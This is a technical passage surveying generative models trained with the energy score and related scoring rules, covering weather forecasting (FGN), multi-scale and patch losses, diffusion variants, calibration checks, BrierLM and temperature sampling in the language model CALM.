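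Even with so little noise, the loss alone does not determine the dependence between locations. If one standard normal number $z$ drives two locations, the outputs $(z, z)$ and $(z, -z)$ have the same marginal distributions and so the same total CRPS, though the locations move together in the first and in opposite directions in the second. A single noise number can also imitate independent noise. If $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $u$ and the fractional part of $1000u$ are almost independent. So the architecture has to favour the right solution. Alet and colleagues offer no guarantee that it does, but speculate that, with 32 degrees of freedom and shared parameters, modelling the dependence is the easiest way to get all the marginals right. This is plausible because nearby points with similar weather pass through the same layers and will usually respond to the noise in similar ways.

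The FGN paper compares FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind diffusion model trained on the joint distribution of the whole map. Most measures in the table depend on how values vary together across places or variables.

| What the CRPS measures | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Each variable at each location | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions 120 to 3,828 km wide | 8.7% |
| Maxima over the same regions | 7.5% |
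| Wind speed, computed from two wind components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

FGN's average predicted track for tropical cyclones was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead. FGN produced a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one TPU chip, eight times faster than GenCast.

FGN has a size advantage in this comparison because it combines four separately trained networks of about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has 57 million in total. Alet and colleagues therefore also tested one network of GenCast's size with GenCast's 12-hour step, trained only on single steps. It still had a better CRPS than GenCast on more than 90% of targets, by 2.7% on average, and generally did better on regional averages and derived quantities, so the joint structure does not come from the extra size or from training on rollouts.

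Some of FGN's humidity fields contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 noise numbers constrain the output slightly too much, forcing false correlations between neighbours. They also replaced one trained network after noticing from its spectra that its rollouts were unstable, and the single-step version had rare unstable rollouts too. A marginal loss can't be relied on to reveal faults like these, so other checks are needed to find them.

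The approach has become standard in weather forecasting. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (July 2026) lists FGN, FourCastNet 3 and Huracan among the global models that train with the CRPS, following AIFS-CRPS. It compares pointwise with multivariate spatial losses to test whether the success depends on the loss being pointwise.

Outside weather forecasting, Remy and colleagues fine-tuned image-reconstruction models that were overconfident after ordinary diffusion training. They measured calibration with a score that equals 0.67 for a calibrated model and is lower for an overconfident one. On an inverse-scattering task, which recovers an image of cell nuclei from scattered waves, fine-tuning with the pixel-wise CRPS raised this score to 0.57 and fine-tuning with the energy score raised it to 0.53, so both models remained overconfident. On a fluid-flow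 task, both losses brought the score into the calibrated range. The two losses performed similarly in these experiments.

### Patches, pairs, spectra and scales

Another option is to score features that contain the dependence of interest. Let $\varphi$ be any fixed function, such as one that cuts a patch from an image. The energy score of $\varphi(X)$ against $\varphi(y)$ is proper, because the right distribution of $X$ gives the right distribution of $\varphi(X)$. It is strictly proper only if $\varphi$ discards nothing. Adding the ordinary energy score makes the total strictly proper, by the lemma on sums of scores, but the loss still responds only weakly to errors in any dependence that $\varphi$ discards.

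Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the patched energy score on WeatherBench, a public archive of past weather. Their network forecast only the geopotential at 500 hPa, three days ahead on a grid of 32 by 64 points. The patched score computes the energy score on a small square, slides the square across the map and adds up the results. Patches make the loss steeper because they have fewer dimensions. By the Gaussian formula, a wrong mean raises the loss 4,100 times as much as an equally large error in the correlations on the full map, but only 132 times as much on an 8 by 8 patch.

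They also tried the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of locations. With higher as better, it is

$$S(p,y) = -\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p - \mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2 ,$$

where the exponent $p$ (here 1) is unrelated to the distribution, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are larger for locations that are closer together. The score looks directly at how values vary together, but adding 10 to every value of every sample leaves it unchanged, and so does reversing all their signs. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore added it to a strictly proper score. The kernel score in the table uses a Gaussian kernel, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

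| Training loss | Calibration error | Error of the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0863 | 0.1208 |
| Energy and patches of 16 by 16 | 0.0690 | **0.1186** |
| Energy and patches of 8 by 8 | **0.0550** | 0.1189 |
| Energy and variogram | 0.0899 | 0.1192 |
| Kernel | 0.0797 | 0.1200 |
| Kernel and variogram | 0.1704 | 0.1203 |

Patches of 8 by 8 cut the calibration error by more than a third. However, this error compares forecast intervals with observed frequencies at each location separately, so it doesn't test the dependence that patches are meant to help the network learn. Patches also reduced the error of a network trained by plain regression from 0.1162 to 0.1147. Such a network has no spread or dependence to learn, so some of the benefit must have another cause. The patched score doesn't measure long-range dependence, which only the added energy score covers, and the user has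 to choose the patch size and the weight.

The variogram score did not improve calibration, and it takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of locations. The small map already has 4 million ordered pairs, which forced Pacchiardi and colleagues to use smaller batches, and a grid like FGN's has about a trillion. In tests by Marcotte and colleagues, the variogram score complemented the CRPS because it detected wrong standard deviations well but wrong means badly, so combining the two may still be useful for small outputs.

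For sound, the main problem is that the Euclidean distance between waveforms is a bad measure of similarity. A pure tone and the same tone half a period later sound identical, but the distance between their waveforms is twice the distance from either one to silence. *A Spectral Energy Distance for Parallel Speech Synthesis* (Gritsenko et al., 2020) therefore measures distances between spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency in each short stretch of sound. It uses windows of several lengths and keeps both the fit term and the spread term. A waveform and its negative have the same spectrogram, so this score is not strictly proper for waveforms, but the two sound almost identical.

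In weather models, large weather systems contain most of the variation in a map, so they dominate a pointwise loss, and errors in fine detail barely change it. A loss can instead score the map at several scales, for example after averaging over regions of different sizes. Suppose 100 locations each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.71. If a model draws each location independently from its correct distribution, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The pointwise CRPS is the same in both cases, but the CRPS of the average penalizes the model for underestimating the standard deviation by a factor of seven.

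*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) adds a multi-scale component to the almost fair CRPS in ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS. It reports better control of small-scale variability with no loss of forecast skill. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of a physical simulator and a neural network, had already used CRPS terms computed on the map's spectrum. These losses penalize errors at chosen scales more directly than a marginal loss with a well-chosen architecture does, but the designer has to decide which scales matter.

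### Learned features

Nobody knows a good list of features for photographs, and distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of differences in content. For example, shifting a finely striped image by one stripe changes almost every pixel. A second network $h$ can learn the features, with the kernel score computed on $h(X)$ and $h(y)$. This network must be trained against the generator, because if it were also trained to lower the loss, it could map every image to the same point and make the loss constant. The usual method, MMD-GAN, proposed by Li and colleagues in 2017, trains $h$ to make the maximum mean discrepancy between real and generated images as large as possible, and the generator to make it small.

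Training $h$ this way is adversarial training again, with the second network that scoring rules were meant to avoid. Each round updates $h$ for a few optimisation steps on the available data, then updates the generator using a gradient computed with that $h$. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this makes the gradient estimates biased, even though the kernel score gives unbiased estimates when $h$ is fixed. The loss also depends on the current $h$, so one can't use its value on validation data to decide when to stop training or which settings are best. When the model is conditioned on a context, a trainable $h$ also brings back the need for a second outcome from the same context, a problem that Bellemare and colleagues met.

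The score may also lose its strictness. If $h$ returns only the first coordinate of its input, the loss does not constrain the others until $h$ changes. Training therefore depends on updating $h$ quickly enough to expose each new weakness in the generator. Galashov, De Bortoli and Gretton later proposed a method that avoids this adversarial training. It learns the features from data at different noise levels, then uses them to move samples without training a generator.

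### Splitting generation into easier steps

The remaining remedy keeps the energy score but makes the distributions easier to learn. Autoregressive models already do this when they generate a long sequence one short vector at a time. *Reverse Markov Learning* (Shen, Meinshausen and Zhang, 2025) does it for a single large output by first generating a sequence of rougher versions.

They start with a forward process that turns an output $x_0$ into $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ and ends in a known distribution, usually standard Gaussian noise. The process could add a little noise at each step or move in a straight line from the data to the noise. For maps it could replace each block of pixels by its average, so that the later versions are smaller. Training then teaches a generator $g_t$ to undo each step:

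1. Take a training example with context $c$ and output $x_0$, and pick a step $t$ between 1 and $T$ at random.
2. Run the forward process to get the pair $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$.
3. Draw two noise vectors $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, and compute two samples $a = g_t(x_t, c, \varepsilon)$ and $b = g_t(x_t, c, \varepsilon')$.
4. Update $g_t$ by gradient descent on $|x_{t-1} - a| - \tfrac12|a - b|$, averaged over the batch.
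5. Repeat until the loss stops improving.

Step 4 uses half the energy loss, with $x_{t-1}$ as the target and $x_t$ as part of the context. To generate a new output:

1. Draw $\tilde x_T$ from the known distribution.
2. For $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$, draw fresh noise $\varepsilon$ and set $\tilde x_{t-1} = g_t(\tilde x_t, c, \varepsilon)$.
3. Return $\tilde x_0$.

If every $g_t$ is exact, so is the output. The starting point $\tilde x_T$ has the right distribution by construction. If $\tilde x_t$ has the same distribution as $x_t$, and $g_t$ samples correctly from the distribution of $x_{t-1}$ given $x_t$, then the pair $(\tilde x_{t-1}, \tilde x_t)$ has the same distribution as $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$, so $\tilde x_{t-1}$ has the same distribution as $x_{t-1}$. Repeating the argument down to $t = 1$ proves the claim. $\square$ The only conditions on the forward process are at its two ends, and the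 proof holds for any number of steps, whereas ordinary diffusion sampling is exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

Shen and colleagues first tried generating a mixture of three small, well-separated Gaussian clusters in the plane. A single-step generator found the clusters but also scattered many samples between them, because a smooth function of the noise has to cross the gaps. The samples were much better with five steps and very close to the true distribution with ten.

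They then generated monthly rainfall maps of central Europe with 128 by 128 points. The forward process had seven steps. The first six each averaged blocks of 2 by 2 points, reducing the map to 2 by 2, and the last went to Gaussian noise. Versions with four and three steps used larger blocks. The seven-step version did best on every measure, including the energy distance for the whole map, and the three-step maps looked patchy. They did not test more than seven steps or include a diffusion baseline in the comparison.

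In the pooling example, the generator already has the coarse map as context when it adds the finest detail, so the distribution it must learn contains little long-range dependence. But the final step still has 16,384 outputs, and the energy score is as insensitive as before to dependence among the local details. Scoring that step on patches would combine naturally with the split.

Shen and colleagues prove that, for a smooth forward process, the randomness of each reverse step vanishes as the number of steps grows, so in the limit only the mean of each step matters. The energy score is most sensitive to the mean, and least-squares regression can learn it too. This is why ordinary diffusion models need many steps and can do without a distributional loss.

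De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules*, develop the same idea for diffusion models. In a diffusion model, a network is usually trained to predict the average clean image given a noisy image $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\varepsilon$ is noise. De Bortoli and colleagues give the network an extra noise input and train it with the energy loss, so that it returns a sample $\hat x_0$ of the clean image rather than the average. Their paper appeared in the same month as that of Shen and colleagues, who write that they had explained their idea to members of the DeepMind group in late 2024. De Bortoli and colleagues acknowledge a communication from Shen on the subject.

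To move from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the sampler computes the noise that $\hat x_0$ implies, $\hat\varepsilon = (x_t - (1-t)\hat x_0)/t$, and mixes the two again at the new level, $x_s = (1-s)\hat x_0 + s\hat\varepsilon$. A variant also adds some fresh noise. Suppose the data are $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and the sampler takes a single step from pure noise to clean data. An ordinary diffusion model outputs the average clean value, 0, which never occurs in the data, whereas a network that returns samples outputs $-1$ or $1$.

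In a Gaussian example, scoring the clean and noisy images together as one long vector gave noisier loss estimates over a wide range of settings than scoring the clean image given the noisy one.

On four image datasets, the new loss gave better FID than ordinary diffusion when the sampler took few steps, by a factor of about three for class-conditional images and 1.5 for unconditional ones. With many steps, ordinary diffusion was better. De Bortoli and colleagues suspect that an imperfect sampling network adds some noise at each step and that these errors accumulate.

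They therefore multiplied the spread term by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The loss is the energy loss at $\lambda = 1$ and the usual regression loss at $\lambda = 0$ with $\alpha = 2$. For Gaussian data and $\alpha = 1$, a $\lambda$ below 1 narrows each prediction exactly as the factor $c$ does in the plug-in estimator. In a Gaussian test, increasing the number of steps from 5 to 100 brought the variance of the final output closer to the true variance, because each prediction then matters less. The best $\lambda$ for images fell as the number of steps rose.

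De Bortoli and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a controller for a simulated robot arm. The controller outputs eight actions of seven numbers each, and the loss used 16 samples per example. With 2 or 16 sampling steps, a positive $\lambda$ gave the highest success rate on a benchmark of ten long tasks. With 50 steps, $\lambda = 0$ was best by a small margin.

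## Checking the trained model and controlling its samples

### What the value of the loss means

The energy loss of a trained model is hard to interpret because even a perfect model has a loss of $\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$, which can't be computed from a dataset with one outcome per context. The loss also depends on the scale of the latent space, so Shao and colleagues don't use it to evaluate the language model CALM. The loss can rank two models only if both predict the same vectors from the same contexts, so it can't be used to compare models with different autoencoders.

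Even where the comparison is valid, a flawed model's loss can be close to the lowest possible value. Suppose the data are standard normal and the model has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. Its expected loss is 1.131, compared with a minimum of 1.128. *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance* (2025) similarly concludes that, for any model already close to the truth, training on this loss should match the mean more precisely than the second moment.

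If many real outcomes are available for the same context, one can estimate the energy distance itself, which is zero for a perfect model, although estimates from finite samples are not. With the plug-in formula, two independent sets of $N$ real outcomes have an average distance of $2\delta/N$, where $\delta = \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$, which is a natural reference value. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) warns that a model can score below this reference without being better than the real distribution. A deterministic model that always returns the same $N$ points has an expected score of $D_1 + \delta/N$, where $D_1$ is the true energy distance between those points and the data. For 100 evenly spaced points and uniform data between 0 and 1, this is about 0.0033, compared with 0.0067 for fresh samples from the uniform distribution.

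### Comparing the two terms

A more useful check takes the loss apart. If the model is right, then $X$, $X'$ and $Y$ are independent draws from one distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}|X-Y| = \mathbb{E}|X-X'| .$$

The average sample-to-target distance must equal the average sample-to-sample distance, and Holovchak and colleagues use this condition as a sanity check during training. The check requires no extra computation because the loss already contains both averages, but one has to log them separately.

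The ratio of the sample-to-sample distance to the sample-to-target distance is 1 for a correct model. A ratio below 1 means that the model is too narrow or off-centre, and a ratio above 1 means that it is too wide. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.9, the ratio is 0.946, which is more than 5% off, although the loss is only 0.3% above its minimum. The ratio is more sensitive because it changes in proportion to a small error in the spread, while the loss changes with the square of that error.

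The check also catches the common programming mistake of training with the plug-in estimator. In the Gaussian example for that estimator, the best model satisfies $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2} = 1 - 1/N$, and the left side is this ratio. Training with two samples would therefore give a ratio of 0.5, provided that the logged sample-to-sample distance leaves out each sample's distance to itself.

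A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the model is right. If the data are standard normal, a model with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.43 passes, because its extra width offsets the error in its mean. A model that ignores the context and draws every sample from the overall distribution of outcomes also passes, because $X$, $X'$ and $Y$ again all have the same distribution once we average over contexts.

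Forecasters use a version with squared distances, the spread–skill ratio. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for emulating the climates of exoplanets, defines it as the square root of the ratio of the samples' total variance to the total squared error of their mean. A value near 1 indicates calibration. One of the benchmark's two probabilistic baselines was consistently overconfident by this measure. Randomness in the mean of $N$ samples multiplies the expected squared error of a perfect model by $1+1/N$, so the target is below 1, at 0.99 for 64 samples and 0.82 for two.

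An overall ratio of spread to error can hide errors that cancel, such as too little spread in hard cases and too much in easy ones. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) groups forecasts by their spread and compares spread with error within each group. This reveals the canceling errors, but the model that ignores the context still passes because all its forecasts have the same spread, which matches their average error.

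### Coverage and ranks

When the outcome is a single number, one can check the whole shape of the model's distribution by drawing $N$ samples for each context and finding the rank of the true outcome among them. If the model is right, the outcome is one more draw from the same distribution, so each of the $N+1$ possible ranks has probability $1/(N+1)$. A histogram of the ranks over many contexts should then be flat. A U shape means the truth falls outside the samples too often, so the model's distribution is too narrow. A hump in the middle means it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased.

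Interval coverage is another form of the same check. With nine samples, the range from the smallest to the largest should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The Gaussian model trained with the plug-in estimator and two samples has a standard deviation of 0.38 when the true value is 1, so its 80% interval contains the outcome only 37% of the time.

For images or maps, one can make a histogram for each coordinate, but this doesn't test the dependence between coordinates. The model that ignores the context also produces flat histograms at every coordinate.

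### A coverage loss that needs only samples

The coverage loss that Remy and colleagues proposed in November 2026 avoids both weaknesses. It builds on TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), a 2023 test by Lemos and colleagues that reduces a high-dimensional output to a single number, its distance from a chosen reference point. The calculation for a batch of $B$ pairs of context and outcome has four steps.

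1. Choose a reference point for each context.
2. Draw samples from the generator for each context, and compute the fraction $s$ that lie closer to the reference point than the true outcome does.
3. Sort the $B$ fractions. If the model is right, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for the same reason that ranks are.
4. Measure how far they are from an even spread, using the integral of the squared gap between their cumulative distribution and the diagonal. It has the closed form

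$$\frac1B\sum_i s_i^2 - \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{k=1}^{B}(2k-1)\,s_{(k)} + \frac13,$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest fraction.

Counting samples gives no gradient, so training replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth sigmoid function.

The choice of reference points determines which errors the check can detect. If every context has the same reference point, the model that ignores the context passes. Even if the point depends on the context, the check can miss errors that cancel between contexts. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally common contexts. With one set of reference points, the true coverage at the 50% level is 70% in the first context and 30% in the second, which averages to 50%. With another set, it is 60% and 40%, which also averages to 50%. Using the first set for the first context and the second set for the second gives 70% and 40%, and the average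 of 55% reveals the error.

The method therefore splits the batch at random with a hyperplane through the space of contexts. Each reference point is a rough estimate of the outcome plus a random displacement, which is the same for all contexts on one side of the hyperplane. The loss is the average of the statistic over many such splits. Remy and colleagues prove that the exact loss is zero only if the model's conditional distribution is correct at almost every context, assuming the true and modelled densities are continuous and positive.

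Unlike the energy loss, this loss isn't an average over single examples, so small batches bias it. The closed form is a plug-in estimate that also pairs each fraction with itself. Its expected value is lowest when the fractions are spread evenly between $1/(2B)$ and $1-1/(2B)$. For the batch size $B = 8$ used in two of the experiments, that range is 0.06 to 0.94 instead of 0 to 1. Remy and colleagues also derive an unbiased version but train with the simpler one.

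Remy and colleagues also tried the coverage loss in their image-reconstruction experiments, alongside fine-tuning with the energy score and the pixel-wise CRPS. They measured calibration with Mira, a score that is 0.67 for a calibrated model, and only the coverage loss reached the calibrated range on all three tasks. On inverse scattering it scored 0.68, where the two scoring rules had left the model overconfident. They also measured the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, which ranges from 0 at best to 0.5 at worst. The coverage loss gave an area of 0.11 on fluid flow, against 0.17 for the better scoring rule, and 0.28 against 0.35 on scattering. An area of 0.28 is still large, so the scattering model is well calibrated by only one of the two measures. On MRI scans the energy score gave the smallest area, though its Mira score still indicated overconfidence.

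The losses corrected different errors. On fluid flow, the scoring rules improved the average reconstruction and slightly reduced the spread, while the coverage loss widened the spread and left the average reconstruction roughly unchanged. Remy and colleagues tuned the weight of each loss only on fluid flow, so the other two comparisons may partly reflect poorly chosen weights. A training step took 1.4 to 2.7 times as long as with the energy score.

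Calibration can also depend on the sampler. The models were trained with 20 diffusion steps, and when the MRI model ran with 100 or 500, it fell out of the calibrated range and scored below a model that had never been trained on coverage.

### Scoring text by matches and collisions

CALM's outputs become discrete once the decoder has turned each vector into four tokens. On runs this short, the two-sample estimate of the Brier score, which fails for whole texts, becomes usable:

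$$\mathbf{1}[x_1=y] + \mathbf{1}[x_2=y] - \mathbf{1}[x_1=x_2]$$

Two independent samples each equal $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and equal each other with probability $\sum_x p(x)^2$, so the expected value is the Brier score, $2p(y) - \sum_x p(x)^2$. If the distance between two outcomes is 0 when they are identical and 1 otherwise, the expression is 1 minus the two-sample energy loss.

| The two samples | Estimate |
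|---|---|
| At least one equals the true outcome | 1 |
| Both wrong, and different from each other | 0 |
| Both wrong, and identical | −1 |

Shao and colleagues apply the estimate to runs of one, two, three and four tokens, always after a true prefix, and treat each run as a single outcome. BrierLM is 100 times the geometric mean of the four scores. For the CALM model with a BrierLM of 4.70, the four scores, also multiplied by 100, were 21.81, 6.88, 2.59 and 1.25. Even a perfect model would generally score below 100, because its Brier score is $\sum_x q(x)^2$, which is small wherever many continuations are plausible.

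To validate BrierLM, they computed it alongside cross-entropy for ordinary Transformers of several sizes at many points in training. The correlation was −0.966, and the rank correlation was −0.991. This is good evidence that BrierLM tracks progress for that kind of model. However, all of those models were trained on cross-entropy, and the two measures can disagree under a different loss, as they did when LLaMA was fine-tuned with the Brier score.

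Rare words are one case where the Brier score and cross-entropy can differ greatly. Suppose half the probability belongs to one common token and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 rare ones. A model that gets the common token right but spreads the other half evenly over only 500 of the rare ones has a Brier score of 0.25000, where higher is better, and a perfect model has 0.25025. The flawed model's cross-entropy is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a quarter of real tokens.

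BrierLM is also a weak test of long text, because it scores at most four tokens at a time and conditions on the true prefix, which keeps the model's mistakes from accumulating. At four tokens, each estimate is −1, 0 or 1 and the average is 0.0125, so it takes roughly 800,000 positions to reduce the standard error to 1% of the score. A very bad model can have a negative Brier score, which makes the geometric mean meaningless.

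### Weighting the spread term

Designers often want samples that are more typical and less varied than the data. One way to get them is to multiply the spread term by a weight $\tau$, as De Bortoli and colleagues did for diffusion models:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tau\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| .$$

Setting the weight $\tau$ on the spread term below 1 narrows the model's distribution by a chosen amount. The image model EAR trained for 750 epochs on the standard loss and then for 50 epochs with $\tau = 0.99$. By the Gaussian formula for a reduced spread term, the model that minimizes this second loss is about 2% too narrow.

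Weights above 1 don't widen the model in the same controlled way. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples move to a single point at a large distance $R$, while the rest stay near the target. The fit term rises by $2\varepsilon R$ and the weighted spread term by $2\tau\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)R$, so the loss changes by

$$2\varepsilon R\,\big(1-\tau(1-\varepsilon)\big).$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the usual small penalty for stray samples, $2\varepsilon^2R$. At $\tau = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it is $-0.0045R$, so the generator can lower its loss without limit by moving 5% of its samples further away. Shao and colleagues rule out weights above 1 for this reason.

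### Smaller noise and guidance

EAR can also trade variety for quality after training. Shao and colleagues multiply the shift that the generative head computes from its input noise by 0.7 and leave the scale and the gate unchanged. This works in practice, but nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. Shrinking the noise itself corrupted the images, possibly because the length of a vector of 64 uniform numbers hardly varies, so noise shrunk to 70% has a length that almost never occurred in training.

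The larger effect comes from classifier-free guidance, a method from diffusion models. During training, EAR replaces the class label with a dummy token in 10% of examples, so the same network learns to generate with and without a label. To draw a sample, the Transformer runs once with the label and once with the dummy, which gives two hidden states, $h_c$ and $h_u$. The head receives

$$h = g\,h_c + (1-g)\,h_u = h_c + (g-1)(h_c-h_u),$$

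where $g$ is the guidance scale. At $g = 1$ this is the ordinary hidden state, and at $g = 3$ it moves a further two steps in the direction that the label changes it. The scale rises linearly while the model fills in the image.

Guidance had the following effects on the smallest EAR model. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

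| | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 5.46 | 0.76 | **0.57** |
| With guidance | **2.83** | **0.82** | 0.54 |

FID was best at a guidance scale of about 3. Beyond that point the images lost variety, but the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises images with confidence, kept rising. Guidance can improve FID even though it moves the images away from the learned distribution, because FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. A sharpened distribution can match those of the real images better than the learned one does, while covering less of the data.

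### Temperature without probabilities

Language models usually control variety with a temperature $T$, which replaces each probability $p(x)$ by $p(x)^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour likely outputs. CALM doesn't compute probabilities, but Shao and colleagues found a way to apply a temperature using repeated draws.

At $T = \tfrac12$, the method draws two four-token chunks, accepts if they are identical, and otherwise starts again. Both draws equal $x$ with probability $p(x)^2$, so the accepted chunks have exactly the target distribution. For other temperatures, the method splits $1/T$ into a whole number $n$ and a remainder $a$ between 0 and 1.

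1. Draw $n$ chunks. If they aren't all identical, start again. If they are, call the chunk $x^*$. If $a = 0$, return it.
2. Set $i = 1$.
3. Draw another chunk. If it equals $x^*$, return $x^*$.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with probability $a/i$. If that doesn't happen, add 1 to $i$ and repeat step 3.

The first step succeeds with a given chunk with probability $p^n$, writing $p$ for $p(x^*)$. The loop in steps 3 and 4 then returns it with probability

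$$p\Big[1 + (1-p)(1-a) + (1-p)^2(1-a)\big(1-\tfrac a2\big) + \dots\Big] = p\cdot p^{a-1} = p^a,$$

because the bracket is the binomial series for $(1-(1-p))^{a-1}$. The product is $p^{n+a} = p^{1/T}$. $\square$

Each draw takes a run of the generative head and the decoder, though not of the Transformer, and the expected number of draws is

$$\frac{n + \sum_x p(x)^{1/T-1}}{\sum_x p(x)^{1/T}},$$

without the sum in the numerator if $a = 0$. The table applies this formula to equally likely chunks, a case where the temperature doesn't even change the distribution.

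| Temperature | Draws with 10 possible chunks | Draws with 1,000 possible chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 1,002 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1/3 | 300 | 3,000,000 |

Sampling takes few draws when the model is confident. If one chunk has probability ½, sampling at $T = \tfrac12$ takes at most 8 draws on average. At low temperatures, most draws are wasted on failed matches. Just below $T = 1$, the loop must keep drawing until it finds a second copy of a chunk that may be very rare, and the expected number of draws approaches the number of possible chunks.

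For temperatures of the form $1/n$, a batch approximation makes better use of the draws than the exact method. Suppose $T = \tfrac12$ and ten draws give A, C, A, D, B, E, A, F, B, G. The exact method compares them two at a time, finds no match in any of the five pairs and discards all ten. The approximation counts matches among all 45 possible pairs. Three are pairs of As and one is a pair of Bs, so it returns A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼. If no chunk appears $n$ times, it looks for groups of $n-1$, and so on down to single draws. The result is biased for any finite batch, because it is a ratio of random counts, but it converges to the exact distribution as the batch grows.

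In practice, the batch size mattered more than the temperature. Shao and colleagues measured how often a sample matched the true text and how often two samples matched each other, which are the two parts of the Brier score. Increasing the batch from 1 to 1,000 draws at $T = \tfrac13$ changed both rates much more than lowering the temperature from ½ to ⅙ with 500 draws. A small batch rarely contains three identical chunks, so the algorithm often falls back to pairs or single draws. A batch of one is an ordinary sample whatever the stated temperature.

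They then compared CALM with an ordinary Transformer that had almost the same BrierLM score. With CALM's temperature fixed at ⅓, a batch of 100 behaved like the Transformer at a temperature of 0.6, and a batch of 200 like the Transformer at 0.5. Changing CALM's batch size gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and variety as changing the Transformer's temperature.

The resulting text can still differ, because CALM sharpens whole chunks and a Transformer sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a chunk has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten tokens are equally likely to follow A, but only one can follow B. At $T = \tfrac12$, a Transformer starts with A 69% of the time. Exact sampling over whole chunks starts with B 82% of the time, because each chunk that begins with A has a probability of only 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the chunk that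 begins with B.

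## How the trained models compare with the alternatives

A clean test of a training loss would change only the loss and keep the data, network and tuning effort the same. Few comparisons with the energy loss come close to that, and in most comparisons the designers of the new model also chose the baselines. Chenze Shao co-wrote three of the main papers, on the image model EAR, the language model CALM and the speech model SLED.

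### Diffusion and flow matching

EAR's closest alternative is MAR, an image model from 2024. Both generate vectors in random order with a Transformer and a small head, and EAR uses MAR's autoencoder, but MAR's head runs a diffusion model for each vector. Shao and colleagues compared the two, along with many older systems, at 256 by 256 pixels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

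| Model | Output and training loss | Parameters | FID, unguided | FID, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR-L | Vectors, energy loss | 474M | 3.69 | 2.37 |
| EAR-H | Vectors, energy loss | 937M | 3.16 | 1.97 |
| MAR | Vectors, diffusion loss | 943M | **2.35** | **1.55** |
| GIVT | Vectors, log score | 304M | 5.67 | 3.35 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Whole image, diffusion loss | 675M | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| MAGVIT-v2 | Discrete codes, cross-entropy | 307M | 3.65 | 1.78 |

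EAR takes about one second per image, and MAR takes nearly ten times as long to reach comparable quality. MAR is clearly better than EAR at the same size when it uses all its denoising steps. The gap is larger without guidance, which suggests the diffusion loss matched the distribution of the vectors more closely. EAR's figures reflect a final round of training with a slightly weaker spread term and a reduced noise shift during sampling, both of which its designers tuned for FID.

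Shao and colleagues ran a better controlled test in CALM, swapping the generative head while keeping the Transformer and the autoencoder. They compared the energy head with a diffusion head and a flow-matching head, which learns a velocity that carries noise to data. For each prediction, they trained the diffusion and flow-matching heads on eight copies of the hidden state, to match the energy loss's eight samples. The diffusion head did worst. The flow-matching head learned faster at first, but the energy head ended with a higher BrierLM.

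This test still favours the energy head in one respect, because Shao and colleagues chose the autoencoder's latent size, noise and dropout by how well a language model with an energy head performed with it. The models were also small and trained for 50,000 steps, a fifth of the length of the main runs. Because the training curves cross, the ranking can depend on when training stops.

The speed advantage is smaller against flow matching than against diffusion. Flow matching came close to its best quality in four steps with a midpoint sampler, which runs the head twice per step. If a flow-matching head were the same size as the energy head, about a tenth of CALM's parameters, those eight runs would raise the compute for each vector by roughly 70%, whereas 100 diffusion steps would multiply it by about 11. The tenfold gap between EAR and MAR is therefore probably due more to slow diffusion samplers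 than to iterative heads in general.

On brain recordings, EAG, the generator that Ge and colleagues trained with the energy loss, was faster and produced better samples than LDNS, a latent diffusion model with the same autoencoder. EAG took 10.29 seconds to generate 2,008 trials of a monkey reaching through a maze, 96.9% less than the 330.64 seconds LDNS took with 1,000 denoising steps. It took 84.4% less time than LDNS with 200 steps. The comparison did not include few-step diffusion samplers.

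EAG's error in the average interval between a neuron's spikes was 0.024, compared with 0.037 for LDNS, and EAG also matched the distribution of total spike counts better. The two systems had nearly equal errors in correlations between pairs of neurons (0.0024 and 0.0025, $p = 0.09$). This was the only one of the four measures that tests dependence, and the energy score is least sensitive to errors of this kind. Ge and colleagues report $p < 0.001$ from a Wilcoxon test for the other measures. Their averages cover five folds of the data, which are too few to give such a small p-value, so the test must have used smaller units of data, which may not be independent. The two systems also differ in their networks and in how they generate a sequence, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

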